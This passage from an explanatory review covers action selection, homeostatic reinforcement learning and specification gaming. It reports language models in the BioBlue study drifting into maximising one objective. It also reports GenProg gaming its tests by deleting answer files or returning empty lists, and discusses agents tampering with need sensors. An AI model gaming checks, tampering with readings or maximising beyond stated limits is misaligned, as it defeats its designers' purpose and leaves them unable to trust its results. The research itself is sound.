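If food and water both follow this formula, the agent in the example has an urgency of about 0.86 for food and 0.72 for water, so it eats. Two sensible rules thus lead to opposite choices for the same animal. Deciding which is right would require knowing how each choice affects the animal's future offspring, and Tyrrell argues that nobody can calculate this exactly in a realistic world. Even when its need for food is larger, the animal may do better to drink first if it would die of thirst sooner than of hunger.

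### Dithering and persistence

An agent that considers only its needs can also dither, switching between needs before it has satisfied either. Suppose its hunger and thirst are both 0.4 and it has just reached some food. After one mouthful its hunger drops below its thirst, so it leaves for the water, and after one sip it goes back to the food. If each trip uses more energy than a mouthful provides, the agent starves even though it has plenty of food and water available.

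Cues reduce the problem, because food that is close gives a stronger cue than water that is far away. If the food cue is now 1.0 and the water cue 0.2, and we ignore the thirst that builds up during the meal, the agent in this example keeps eating until its hunger falls to 0.24 under Tyrrell's formula, or to 0.08 under the simple product. In Tyrrell's simulations, animals whose urgency depended mostly on internal needs dithered and walked straight over good food. Both faults disappeared once external cues counted too.

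A designer can also build in persistence directly. In *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching* (2008), Rohlfshagen and Bryson gave agents separate energy stores for eating, drinking and grooming one another. Each store loses 0.1 units per step, and a mouthful adds 1.1. When a store falls below 200, the agent goes to refill it. Without a latch, the agent stops as soon as the store is back at 200, while a latch of 50 makes it continue to 250. Eating and drinking take priority over grooming, and exploring comes last. The table shows how often agents did each of these in 5,000 steps, excluding travel time.

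| Activity | No latch | Latch of 10 | Latch of 50 | Latch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 443 | 452 | 478 | 494 |
| Drinking | 443 | 452 | 479 | 498 |
| Grooming | 0 | 0 | 454 | 468 |
| Exploring | 0 | 0 | 1,414 | 2,037 |

These agents survived their dithering, but it kept them walking for four fifths of their lives. They spent the rest eating and drinking roughly what they needed to replace what they used, about 455 mouthfuls of food and as many of water. A latch of 10 was too small to help because the extra energy lasted only 100 steps, and the walk between food and water could take 212.

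Persistence wastes time when something interrupts the agent. Rohlfshagen and Bryson describe an agent that needs only a few more seconds of grooming when its partner leaves, and then spends minutes chasing another partner. They tested this by forcing agents to move to a different source before the agents had finished. With a latch of 100, one interruption per activity cut exploring from 2,037 steps to 1,119. Three interruptions cut it to 57 steps, and with five the agents did not explore at all.

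Their solution was a flexible latch. An interrupted agent checks whether the store has passed a lower threshold, and if so it treats the need as satisfied for now. This improved at least one activity at every rate of interruption. The best threshold seemed to be the original trigger level of 200, although the differences between thresholds were mostly too small to be significant. In other words, an agent should finish its meal if it isn't interrupted, but it shouldn't start a new search just to top up.

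### Tyrrell's contest between designs

Food and water are only two of the needs in Tyrrell's simulated world. An animal lives on a grid of 25 by 25 squares for at most ten days of 500 steps each. It has to find water and three kinds of nutrient, keep clean, avoid getting too hot or cold, watch for predators on the ground and in the air, and get back to its den by nightfall. It sometimes misperceives its surroundings, and its memory of where things are is unreliable. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies.

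Tyrrell tested five ways of choosing actions, each in about 6,600 lives spread over four versions of the world.

| Design | How it chooses | Matings in the standard world | Average over four worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy | Combines the preferences of all needs | 8.09 | 8.31 |
| Drives | Acts on the most urgent need alone | 6.44 | 6.23 |
| Rigid hierarchy | Picks one winner at each level, from need down to action | 6.69 | 6.11 |
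| Lorenz's reservoirs | Lets pressure build up behind each need | 2.39 | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | Spreads activation between behaviours | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The drives design is the simplest. A predator that is close and clearly visible has an urgency of 0.99, while thirst can never exceed 0.95, so the animal always stops drinking and escapes. But this design ignores every need except the most urgent one. If there is a dangerous place to the north and food to the west, the animal runs south. An animal with a free-flow hierarchy goes west, which takes it away from the danger and towards the food.

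Tyrrell's free-flow design, developed from one by Rosenblatt and Payton, did not work at first. Nearly every need produced a preference for moving in some direction, and together these preferences outweighed any reason to stop. The animals walked constantly, never ate or mated, and scored zero. Tyrrell fixed this by reducing the weight of actions whose benefits were distant or uncertain and replacing the simple sum with a formula that gives the strongest preference more influence than the rest.

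Lorenz's hydraulic model did badly because thirst sets only the rate at which its reservoir fills, so two equally thirsty animals can behave differently if one has been thirsty for longer. In the first version, animals that had gone a long time without mating built up so much pressure to mate that they ignored predators, and Tyrrell had to cap the reservoirs. Although the model did badly, its animals looked more purposeful than any others, which suggests that single-minded behaviour is a poor indicator of good choices.

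Tyrrell regards the scores as fairly weak evidence because he tuned each design by hand, though he spent about the same time on each. The free-flow hierarchy's lead also depended on the simulated world. In a version where perception worked differently and vegetation hid more, it averaged 3.61 matings and the rigid hierarchy averaged 3.48, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When an animal can't see food, it has fewer chances to find a good compromise.

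Bryson later returned to Tyrrell's world in *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, with a hierarchical design that outperformed fully parallel ones. This weakens the case for considering every need at every moment, because a structure that narrows the choice early can do better, at least if it is well designed.

### What went wrong in Maes's network

Pattie Maes proposed a network with no central decision point. Each behaviour, such as drinking or approaching water, is a node. Nodes receive activation from what the animal senses and from its goals, and pass some of it to each other. The animal performs the first behaviour that is currently possible and has enough activation.

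In this network, thirst activates only the drinking node. If no water is within reach, the drinking node passes activation back to the node for approaching water, which can pass it back to the exploring node. Tyrrell attributed most of the network's problems to this arrangement.

One problem is how to combine activation that a node receives from several others. The node for approaching food receives activation from the nodes for eating cereal, eating fruit and catching prey. All three respond to the same hunger, so the network should average their activation to avoid counting hunger three times. The node for exploring also receives activation from several nodes, but these respond to different needs, so the network should add their activation. Nothing in the network distinguishes the two cases. Whichever rule Tyrrell used, some behaviours had an unfair advantage, and a compromise between the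 rules did not solve the problem.

A feedback loop made matters worse, because the nodes for drinking and approaching water keep activating each other while a thirsty animal is not yet at the water. A hungry animal standing on food has no such loop, since it can eat straight away and the eating node passes no activation back. In Tyrrell's example, approaching water has more activation than eating after at most five rounds. Animals therefore walked away from food at their feet to look for water, even when they were about equally hungry and thirsty.

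Tyrrell made the criticism in a journal article, *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection* (1994). In the thesis, Tyrrell acknowledges that Maes had described her design more precisely than others had described theirs, which left less room to interpret it favourably. Maes had also reported good results on planning problems, where an agent works towards a goal through a sequence of steps. But an animal has several goals at once and usually many possible actions, and the network could not weigh these fairly.

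### Evolved agents with no mechanism for choosing

All of Tyrrell's designs contain parts for particular needs or behaviours. In *Evolving Action Selection and Selective Attention without Actions, Attention, or Selection* (1998), Seth asked whether an agent needs such parts. Seth's simulated agent has two wheels and three pairs of sensors, one pair each for food, water and deadly traps. Three links connect each sensor directly to the wheel on the same side, for 18 links in total. The links are not connected to each other, and all are always active.

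The agent has one battery for food and one for water. Both start at 200 and lose one unit per step, and a single item of food or water refills the right one completely. At each step the agent adds (food battery + water battery) / 400 to its fitness, for up to 800 steps. A genetic algorithm with a population of 100 set the shape of every link, including how a battery affects it. According to the supplement to Seth's *The Ecology of Action Selection*, part of that effect follows the formula

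adjusted output = output × (1 + α × (battery − 100) / 100)

where α lies between 0 and 1. With an α of 0.5, a full battery makes the link's output 50% stronger, and an empty one makes it 50% weaker. If the link turns the agent away from food, for example, it will do so more strongly after a meal.

Good agents evolved consistently within about 200 generations. Seth then tested one against a list of requirements that came largely from Tyrrell:

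- Between food and water at equal distances, it went to whichever it needed more, but if that was much further away it took the other.
- On its way to water, it made a detour for extra food if the food was close to its path.
- Between a cluster of three food items and a cluster of three water items, with both batteries at 100, it collected all the food before it went for the water.

In the last result, the agent probably took the second and third food items because they were near. The first had already filled its food battery, so the other two were worth very little. Although this looks like persistence, the agent had no latch and no memory of what it had been doing.

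The agent was also more likely to hit a trap that suddenly appeared between it and some food if its batteries were low. A hungry animal may be right to take more risks. But the test was unusually hard, because the agent had to steer around the trap to reach the only food. In normal conditions it rarely hit a trap.

None of the links corresponded to hunger or thirst. The links from the food sensors depended on the water battery as well as the food battery, and even the response to traps changed with both. A designer could switch off thirst in Tyrrell's drives model by deleting one formula, but Seth's agent has no equivalent part, and changing one link would probably affect how the agent looks for food, finds water and avoids traps.

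Seth presented the model as proof that good choices are possible without a mechanism for choosing, and did not claim that it was the best way to build agents. The task was much easier than Tyrrell's. The sensors measured the distance to the nearest object of each kind without error, and the agent died only if both batteries ran out or it hit a trap. The agent could have survived on food alone, though it would have scored at most about 56% of the maximum.

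### Designed drives in a computer game

Many people first met agents with designed drives in a game. *Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) describes a home-entertainment program in which players interact in real time with artificial animals that have drives such as hunger, tiredness and boredom. In 1998, Times Higher Education reported that the game had sold 600,000 copies. Cliff, an expert in artificial life, had evaluated the game for its creator, Steve Grand, and judged it one of the most complex artificial life environments anyone had made.

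The sales show that people enjoyed looking after such animals, but they are weak evidence of how well the animals looked after themselves. A player who helps a hungry animal also hides the bad choice that left it hungry. The same problem arises with any assistant that people correct as they use it, because its record reflects their choices as well as its own.

### Fixed and changing weights in learned agents

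Designers and evolution set the rules for choosing in most of these experiments. Humphrys argued in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1997) that researchers had overlooked the possibility that agents could learn these rules. The simplest way for an agent to learn them is to give each objective a fixed weight, add up the weighted rewards and let the agent learn from the total.

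Fixed weights can lead an agent to meet one need and neglect the other. Suppose food and water are equally easy to reach, and the agent gets a reward of 0.6 for each mouthful of food and 0.4 for each mouthful of water. It gets the most reward by eating at every step. If the designer raises the weight for water above 0.6, the agent drinks at every step instead. No fixed weights give it a reason to alternate unless neglecting one need eventually reduces its reward, for example by killing it or, as in the hungry-thirsty grid, by preventing it from eating.

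If each weight equals the current need, the agent has a reason to alternate between eating and drinking, because a mouthful becomes less valuable as the need shrinks. The agent then has to sense its needs and learn what to do at each level. With ten levels each of hunger and thirst, it would have to learn about 3,600 situations in the hungry-thirsty grid instead of 144.

Seth's agents suggest a simpler solution. Their fitness function gave both batteries the same fixed weight, yet the agents evolved to seek what they lacked. This happened because the function scored how full the batteries were, and a battery can't hold more than 200 units. An item of food adds only 20 units to a battery at 180, but 150 to one at 50. Fixed weights can therefore work if they apply to levels with an upper limit instead of to the amount consumed. Rewarding an agent for getting closer to a set point has a similar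 effect. However, a plain sum gives the same score to batteries at 200 and 0 as to two batteries at 100. Scoring the lower of the two levels would correct this.

Developers who train language models can face the same choice when they combine scores for different qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and safety. With a fixed weighted sum, a large enough gain in one score can make up for almost any loss in the other. A trained model also has no internal store that runs down when it neglects an instruction during a task. It can respond to a shortage only if the text it is reading shows one, for example through a running total of money spent.

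Learning about each need separately brings back a form of dithering. Suppose an agent stands where three corridors meet, and the corridors lead to food, water and shelter, each two steps away. Reaching any of the three is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent has a separate table of learned values for each need. It adds up the three tables and takes the action with the highest total.

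- A step towards the food is worth 0.99 in the food table. It takes the agent further from the water and the shelter, so it is worth only 0.9703 in each of those tables. The total is 2.931.
- Staying put is worth 0.9801 in every table, a total of 2.940.

The agent stays where it is, and since nothing has changed, it makes the same choice at every step until it dies. Each table's values are calculated as if the agent will head for that table's own goal from the next step onwards, which cannot be true for all three. With only two corridors, the agent does leave, because a step towards the food totals 1.9603, slightly more than the 1.9602 for staying put. A single table that learns from the combined reward avoids the trap, because its values estimate the reward from visiting all three goals in turn.

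## Drives that can be satisfied

An agent that receives the same reward for every mouthful never has a reason to stop eating. Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives it a reason by making the reward depend on how much the food helps the agent's body. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) develops the theory from a version the pair published in 2011. The theory revives Clark Hull's idea that relief from a need is rewarding and combines it with modern learning algorithms. Some AI safety researchers hope that such drives could also make agents safer, because an agent whose needs can be satisfied has less to gain from extreme actions.

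### Reward as the reduction of a need

The theory describes the agent's body by a list of internal variables, h₁, h₂ and so on, such as its stores of food and water. Each has a set point, written h*. A single number, the drive D, measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive grows. When both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. If an action changes the internal state from H to H + K, the agent receives the resulting fall in the drive as its reward:

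r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the set points for food and water are both 10, and D is the straight-line distance. The agent starts with 4 units of food and 8 of water.

| Food, water | Action | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | Eats 3 | 6.32 | 3.61 | 2.72 |
| 4, 8 | Drinks 3 | 6.32 | 6.08 | 0.24 |
| 7, 8 | Eats 3 | 3.61 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| 10, 8 | Drinks 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
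| 10, 10 | Eats 3 | 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 |

At the start, eating brings about eleven times as much reward as drinking. The second meal brings less reward than the first, and once the food store is full, only drinking brings any reward. When both stores are at their set points, eating or drinking more brings a negative reward.

With the straight-line distance, the second meal loses value only because the agent is also thirsty. If its water were already at 10, both meals would be worth 3. Keramati and Gutkin therefore prefer exponents with n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortage, so an agent that is 6 units short gets 36 − 9 = 27 for the first meal and 9 for the second. The agent also avoids risk, because a certain meal of 3 units is worth 27, while a coin toss between nothing and 6 units is worth 18 on average.

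One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. With the straight-line distance, the first meal gives a reward of 2.72 when the agent has 8 units of water, but 1.46 when it has 2. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to animals, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

The formula is closely related to the rule that multiplies a need by an opportunity. When the drive is the square of a shortage d, a meal of k units brings a reward of

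2dk − k²

The first part is twice the need multiplied by the size of the meal. Subtracting the second part makes the reward negative when the meal is too large for the need. If the agent is only 1 unit short, a meal of 3 units brings a reward of 6 − 9 = −3, whereas the first part alone would still make the meal attractive.

### Why this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its deviation from its set points, as long as it values later rewards less than earlier ones. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step and γ the discount factor, adding up the rewards gives

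total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the sum of later deviations.

Suppose an agent is 6 units short of food and its drive is the straight-line distance to its set point. It can go directly to the set point, with shortages of 3 and then 0, or take a detour through shortages of 9, 3 and 0. Without discounting, both routes bring a total reward of 6, because the agent later regains any reward it loses on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route brings 5.70 and the detour 4.83. An agent that did not discount would have no reason to avoid the detour, even if a shortage of 9 nearly killed it.

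The proof also compares only routes that end at the set point. It assumes that the set points are fixed, that the agent senses its internal state exactly, and that its estimate of each meal's effect is right on average.

Because the agent learns about future rewards, it can act before it needs anything, which Hull's theory could not explain. In one experiment, rats received a daily ethanol injection after the same cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response because it reduced their total deviation from normal temperature over the day.

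Learning by trial and error could be fatal if an agent had to try extreme states to find out that they were bad. Keramati and Gutkin tested this with 100,000 simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point and did not know which direction was better. None got further than 61 units away in 1,500 steps, because each step outwards brought a small punishment that made another less likely. But each action could change the internal state by only one unit, and learning from small punishments would not protect an agent that could kill itself with a single action.

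### From a battery to a four-legged animal

Distance from a set point is a proxy for danger. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, started instead from the probability of staying alive. The chance of surviving many steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Since reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, the agent can use

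r = log(probability of surviving the next step)

Yoshida tested this in a grid of nine cells with a food object and a harmful one. The agent's battery lost 1% of its capacity at every step and gained 5 points from food. The chance of survival was highest at a battery level E of 60. Unless the agent had eaten the harmful object, which halved its chance of survival, the reward was

r = −(E − 60)² / 1,000

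The reward was based on the squared distance between the agent's battery level and a set point of 60. The agent had a 90% chance of surviving the next step at a level of 50, but only a 20% chance with a full battery at 100. It learned to survive using this reward.

Maximising the average logarithm is more cautious than maximising survival. Suppose one policy gives every agent a 40% chance of living to the end, while another gives half the agents a 90% chance and the rest 10%. The second policy keeps more agents alive, 50% on average, but its average logarithm is lower, so the first policy earns a higher reward.

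Later work brought the approach closer to real bodies. Yoshida (2018) describes agents that used visual input to learn to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several rewards and found that the change in drive worked best. According to Keramati and Gutkin's proof, punishing the agent at every step for its remaining deviation should favour the same policies as rewarding the change in drive. Rewarding the change probably helps because the agent is rewarded as soon as it eats.

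Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints. It lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, and each colour supplied a different nutrient. The set point for each nutrient level was 0, and the animal died if either level fell below −1 or rose above 1, so it could die of overeating. Without food, an animal that started at its set points would starve in about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes of simulated time.

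The reward was 100 times the fall in the squared distance from the set points, minus small penalties for tilting and effort. Nothing in it rewarded walking, but over about 150 million training steps the animals learned to walk to food and choose the colour they lacked.

Yoshida and colleagues then gave both colours of ball the same fixed mixture of nutrients, so the animals could no longer balance their diet. They mostly settled near the compromise with the smallest total error, which biologists have also seen in locusts. But when the mixture was mostly the red nutrient, the animals ate too much of it. Those short of the blue nutrient probably kept eating blue balls, as they had learned in training, although these balls now contained mostly the red nutrient. The colour had become a proxy for the nutrient, as the lamp had for Khepera's charger, and a reward with a stopping point did not prevent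 the mistake.

The balance also depended on how much weight each nutrient had in the drive. As Yoshida and colleagues increased the weight on blue up to 16 times that on red, the animals tolerated larger errors in red and nearly ignored it. The averages include only animals that survived the whole test, so they overstate how well the animals coped. In some conditions, too few of the 20 survived to give a usable result.

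In *Combining Evolution and Learning in Computational Ecosystems*, Strannegård, Xu and colleagues (2020) gave a generic artificial animal, or animat, a different kind of satiable drive. Researchers can configure the animat as a spider, a fish or a bird, but its rules for deciding and learning stay the same. Each need is a variable between 0 and 1, where 1 means complete satisfaction and 0 means death for needs such as energy and water. Pain is represented by a variable called integrity, and temperature by two variables, warmth and coolness, which both equal 1 at the ideal temperature. The animat acts to keep all its variables as high as possible. Eating when full brings neither benefit nor punishment, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's theory it is punished.

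The animat learns separate values for each need. Separate values can trap an agent between goals. However, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) reports that separate learners had an advantage in a grid world where an agent runs short of other resources if it stays beside a good source of one.

### Language models asked to keep a balance

The case for satiable drives as a safety measure starts from a common worry that an AI might maximise one quantity at the expense of everything else. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta restate Pihlakas's earlier argument that an agent has less incentive for extreme behaviour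 if its goal has an ideal range, because going beyond that range harms the same goal. Pihlakas had also built eight grid worlds to test agents for problems such as overusing shared resources or pursuing one goal at the expense of others.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula supports the argument, because it punishes every step beyond the set point. But the punishment limits behaviour only if the agent responds to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models would do so in four simple text-based tasks:

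- harvesting a renewable resource without running it down
- keeping one level close to a target
- keeping two independent levels close to their targets
- raising two totals together, with diminishing returns from each.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were tested in ten runs of 100 steps per task. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history, the current readings and a separate reward for each objective. It then returned one or two numbers, such as how much to consume.

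In the tasks with target levels, each unit consumed earned 1 point. Random changes moved the levels up or down, with a slight downward trend. The model lost no points while a level was within 10 units of its target, but outside that range it lost 10 points per unit of deviation at every step. Consuming more than necessary was therefore a bad strategy even if points were the only goal.

Both models usually managed a single level well. With two levels or totals, they often began sensibly but then concentrated on one. The table shows four of these failures.

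| Task and model | What the model did | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, GPT-4o mini | Kept both near their targets for 41 steps, then overfed B | A 5 above target, B 227 above |
| Two levels, GPT-4o mini | Overfed B from step 8, later adding 5 to most portions | A 3 above target, B 10,978 above |
| Two totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gave everything to A from step 11 | A at 1,076, B at 154 |
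| Two totals with a hint to balance them, GPT-4o mini | Gave everything to B from step 6 | A at 125, B at 1,105 |

In the second of these runs, the model earned 325 points for a late portion but lost more than 100,000 for the excess. In the third, it earned about 1 point for its last harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. One more unit of B would have earned about seven times as much as one more unit of A, even before counting the penalty.

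Pihlakas and Kuriakose searched the logs by hand for recurring patterns and did not publish failure rates, so their examples show that these failures can happen but not how common they are. Some runs stayed balanced to the end. Averages would have hidden some of the failures, because the models failed at different times and favoured different objectives.

The harvesting task produced milder mistakes. GPT-4o mini let the resource grow to its maximum of 20 units, then repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units. By the task's formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing the supply. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and slowed the regrowth.

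Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy patterns in their own earlier answers, fall back on maximising when uncertain, or have learned from training rewards that simply add up different objectives. They also suggest that long, repetitive tasks may change the models' internal activity in ways that make their behaviour less reliable. The run with growing portions fits the copying explanation particularly well, since 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy sequence to continue. The models don't need the history to do the tasks, so rerunning the tasks without it would be a simple test.

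These results do not contradict Keramati and Gutkin's proof, because the language models had not been trained on the tasks' rewards and only read them as text. BioBlue therefore tests whether a model will stick to a limited goal described to it. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's, so the failures may be less common now. Still, they show that clearly stating a limit and reporting the penalty for exceeding it at every step was not always enough to keep the models within it.

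### What a stopping point does not limit

Even an agent trained successfully on a satiable drive may take extreme measures to protect its set point. A full store removes the reason to eat, but the agent still benefits from securing its next meal. Strannegård and colleagues note that a full animat might store energy outside its body, where their model's upper limit does not apply. An agent could also guard a food source or keep competitors away. An agent with a 99% chance of staying supplied can still gain by raising that chance to 99.9%.

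Such an agent may also accept harm now to prevent more harm later. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system recover. The same kind of foresight could justify an artificial agent taking precautions that harm it in the short term.

The discount factor limits how far ahead these precautions are worth taking. With a factor of 0.99, a deviation 1,000 steps ahead counts for 0.004% as much as one now, but with 0.9999 it counts for about 90%. A designer can lower the factor to make an agent less concerned with distant threats, but the agent will also prepare less well for them. Penalizing effort or side effects could also help, but the designer has to know what to penalize.

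An agent might also tamper with the sensor that measures its need. If it can hold its food gauge at 10, it avoids the punishment for hunger without eating. Keramati and Gutkin propose that reward in animals depends on an early estimate, based on taste, of what food or water will do for the body, rather than directly on the body's state. This would explain the appeal of saccharin, and why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to work for water by mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach.

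A set point limits what an agent gains by tampering with its readings, because a reading above the set point is worse than one exactly on it. But a false reading stops the agent from correcting the real shortage, much as the free action in Metoyer's puzzles left agents with little guidance towards the solution. BioBlue provides no evidence about tampering, because the models could not change the readings directly.

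The set points may be wrong, or another reward may shift them. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus T for each portion of very tasty food. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each portion contains K units, the agent behaves as though its set point were T/(2K) units higher. With portions of 3 units and a bonus of 12, an agent designed to stop at 10 treats 12 as its set point.

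Whether the agent stops depends on how the drive grows with distance from the set point. If the drive is the squared distance, each extra portion brings a larger punishment than the last, and the punishment eventually outweighs any fixed bonus per portion. If the drive is the straight-line distance and the agent has a single need, each portion of 3 units beyond the set point brings a punishment of exactly 3. With a bonus of 4 per portion, the agent would gain 1 each time and never have a reason to stop. An agent with an unreachable set point, such as a target for money far beyond anything it can earn, will behave all its life much like one with no limit.

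Some goals have no obvious set point. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not cover rewards such as novelty or social contact unless the body regulates them in a similar way. For goals without a natural limit, Pihlakas and Kuriakose use diminishing returns. Under their logarithmic reward, each doubling of a total adds about 70 points, so the agent has a reason to balance its goals but no reason to stop pursuing them.

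A satisfied agent also has no built-in reason to help anyone else. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) addresses this by linking agents' internal states, so that one agent's need can become part of another's. In the paper's environments with moving agents, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it. An agent can learn to infer its partner's energy from emotional displays with a decoder trained on its own states. The sensor problem then extends to the partner, because hiding the partner's display could relieve the agent's shared distress as effectively as sharing food.

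## High scores that missed the designers' purpose

An agent can relieve its own distress, and so earn its reward, by hiding its partner's display instead of feeding its partner. Evolution can produce similar failures in agents that learn nothing and sense no reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. The journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020.

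The organisers used the field's mailing lists to ask for stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Researchers whose robots learned to walk as intended had little reason to reply, so the stories show that such failures happen in many kinds of system, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues think badly chosen measures are probably the most common source of surprise in the field, though this is an impression from experience rather than a count.

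The failures had three main causes, and each requires a different fix. Some measures rewarded the wrong thing, some simulators got the physics wrong, and some agents used real physical effects that nobody had considered.

### Measures that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims simulated creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and neural networks evolved together. On land, a creature's fitness was its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. If the program tracks the middle of the body, a 10-metre tower that topples moves 5 metres without taking a step, an average of half a metre per second, and a taller tower scores higher. Sims fixed the test by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

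Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some creatures were tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some tall creatures improved the jumping score almost tenfold. These had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Each kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

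GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, counts how many tests each candidate passes. In one evaluation, the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. That program would have failed a test that also checked whether the output contained the original numbers.

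In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With no answers to compare against, the tests gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. The researchers discovered this when they inspected programs that suddenly had perfect scores but plainly didn't work. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. GenProg eventually produced real repairs after researchers changed the tests or banned certain actions.

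### Errors in simulated physics

Sims's swimming creatures exploited the way the simulator calculated motion. It used the Euler method, which moves each body part in small time steps and treats its speed and the forces on it as constant during a step. The error is tiny for slow movements but grows quickly for fast ones. A weight bouncing on an ideal spring, for example, should keep the same energy forever. The simplest Euler method multiplies that energy at every step by

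1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of a step and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωh is 0.01, the weight gains about 1% in 100 steps. If ωh is 0.3, its energy grows more than 5,000-fold. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the resulting errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Other creatures launched themselves into the air by knocking two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code.

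Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem with simulated soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed these cells back out, which gave the robots free energy and made them vibrate and drift along. The team increased the damping on the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator set the length of its time steps.

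Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and solutions scored better if they put less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the program to store, so the calculation rolled over to zero and the most violent braking got the best score.

Asking what would happen in the real world can help separate a faulty simulator from a wrong measure. A real tower would fall over just as Sims's creatures did, so a more accurate simulator would not have helped. His twitching swimmers gained energy from rounding errors, which real swimmers could not do, so Sims could keep speed as the measure and correct the simulator.

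### Real effects that nobody had considered

Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a real chip, so simulator errors could not affect the results. A genetic algorithm rearranged the chip's connections to find a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, a circuit did this perfectly. But it worked only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, performance fell, apparently because those parts had influenced the circuit electromagnetically.

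The measure was also accurate, because the circuit did distinguish the signals. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the designer needs. The circuit would be good enough for one chip in one room, but a design for mass production would have to work on many chips at different temperatures. Testing candidates under those conditions would add that unstated requirement to the fitness function.

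Some unexpected solutions don't need to be fixed. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved many ways of walking for a six-legged robot so it could cope with damage. They thought it could never walk with all six feet off the ground, but a simulated robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Evolution can also find a way around a restriction. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot arm's gripper so that its motor could not open or close it, and expected the arm only to push a small box around. Evolved controllers made the arm hit the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers apart and wedged the box between them. The arm could then carry the box to many positions. Disabling the gripper this way for safety would not have stopped the arm from grasping.

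### Why repairs exposed new loopholes

An evolutionary program ranks candidates by their scores, regardless of how they achieved them. If a loophole is easier to reach than the intended behaviour, candidates that use it will usually appear first. If the designers close that loophole, the next easiest route to a high score may be another loophole.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, but the search put every atom at the same point in space. They corrected the model, but the next results broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

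Adding terms to the fitness function can help, but each term covers only a requirement that someone has thought to include. A term for straight driving helped when Mondada and Floreano's robots went in circles. Peter Bentley evolved tables using several measures, including whether the top was flat, whether the table stayed upright under a load and whether it was light enough to carry. The system produced several working designs, and a table built from one of them stayed in use for nearly two decades.

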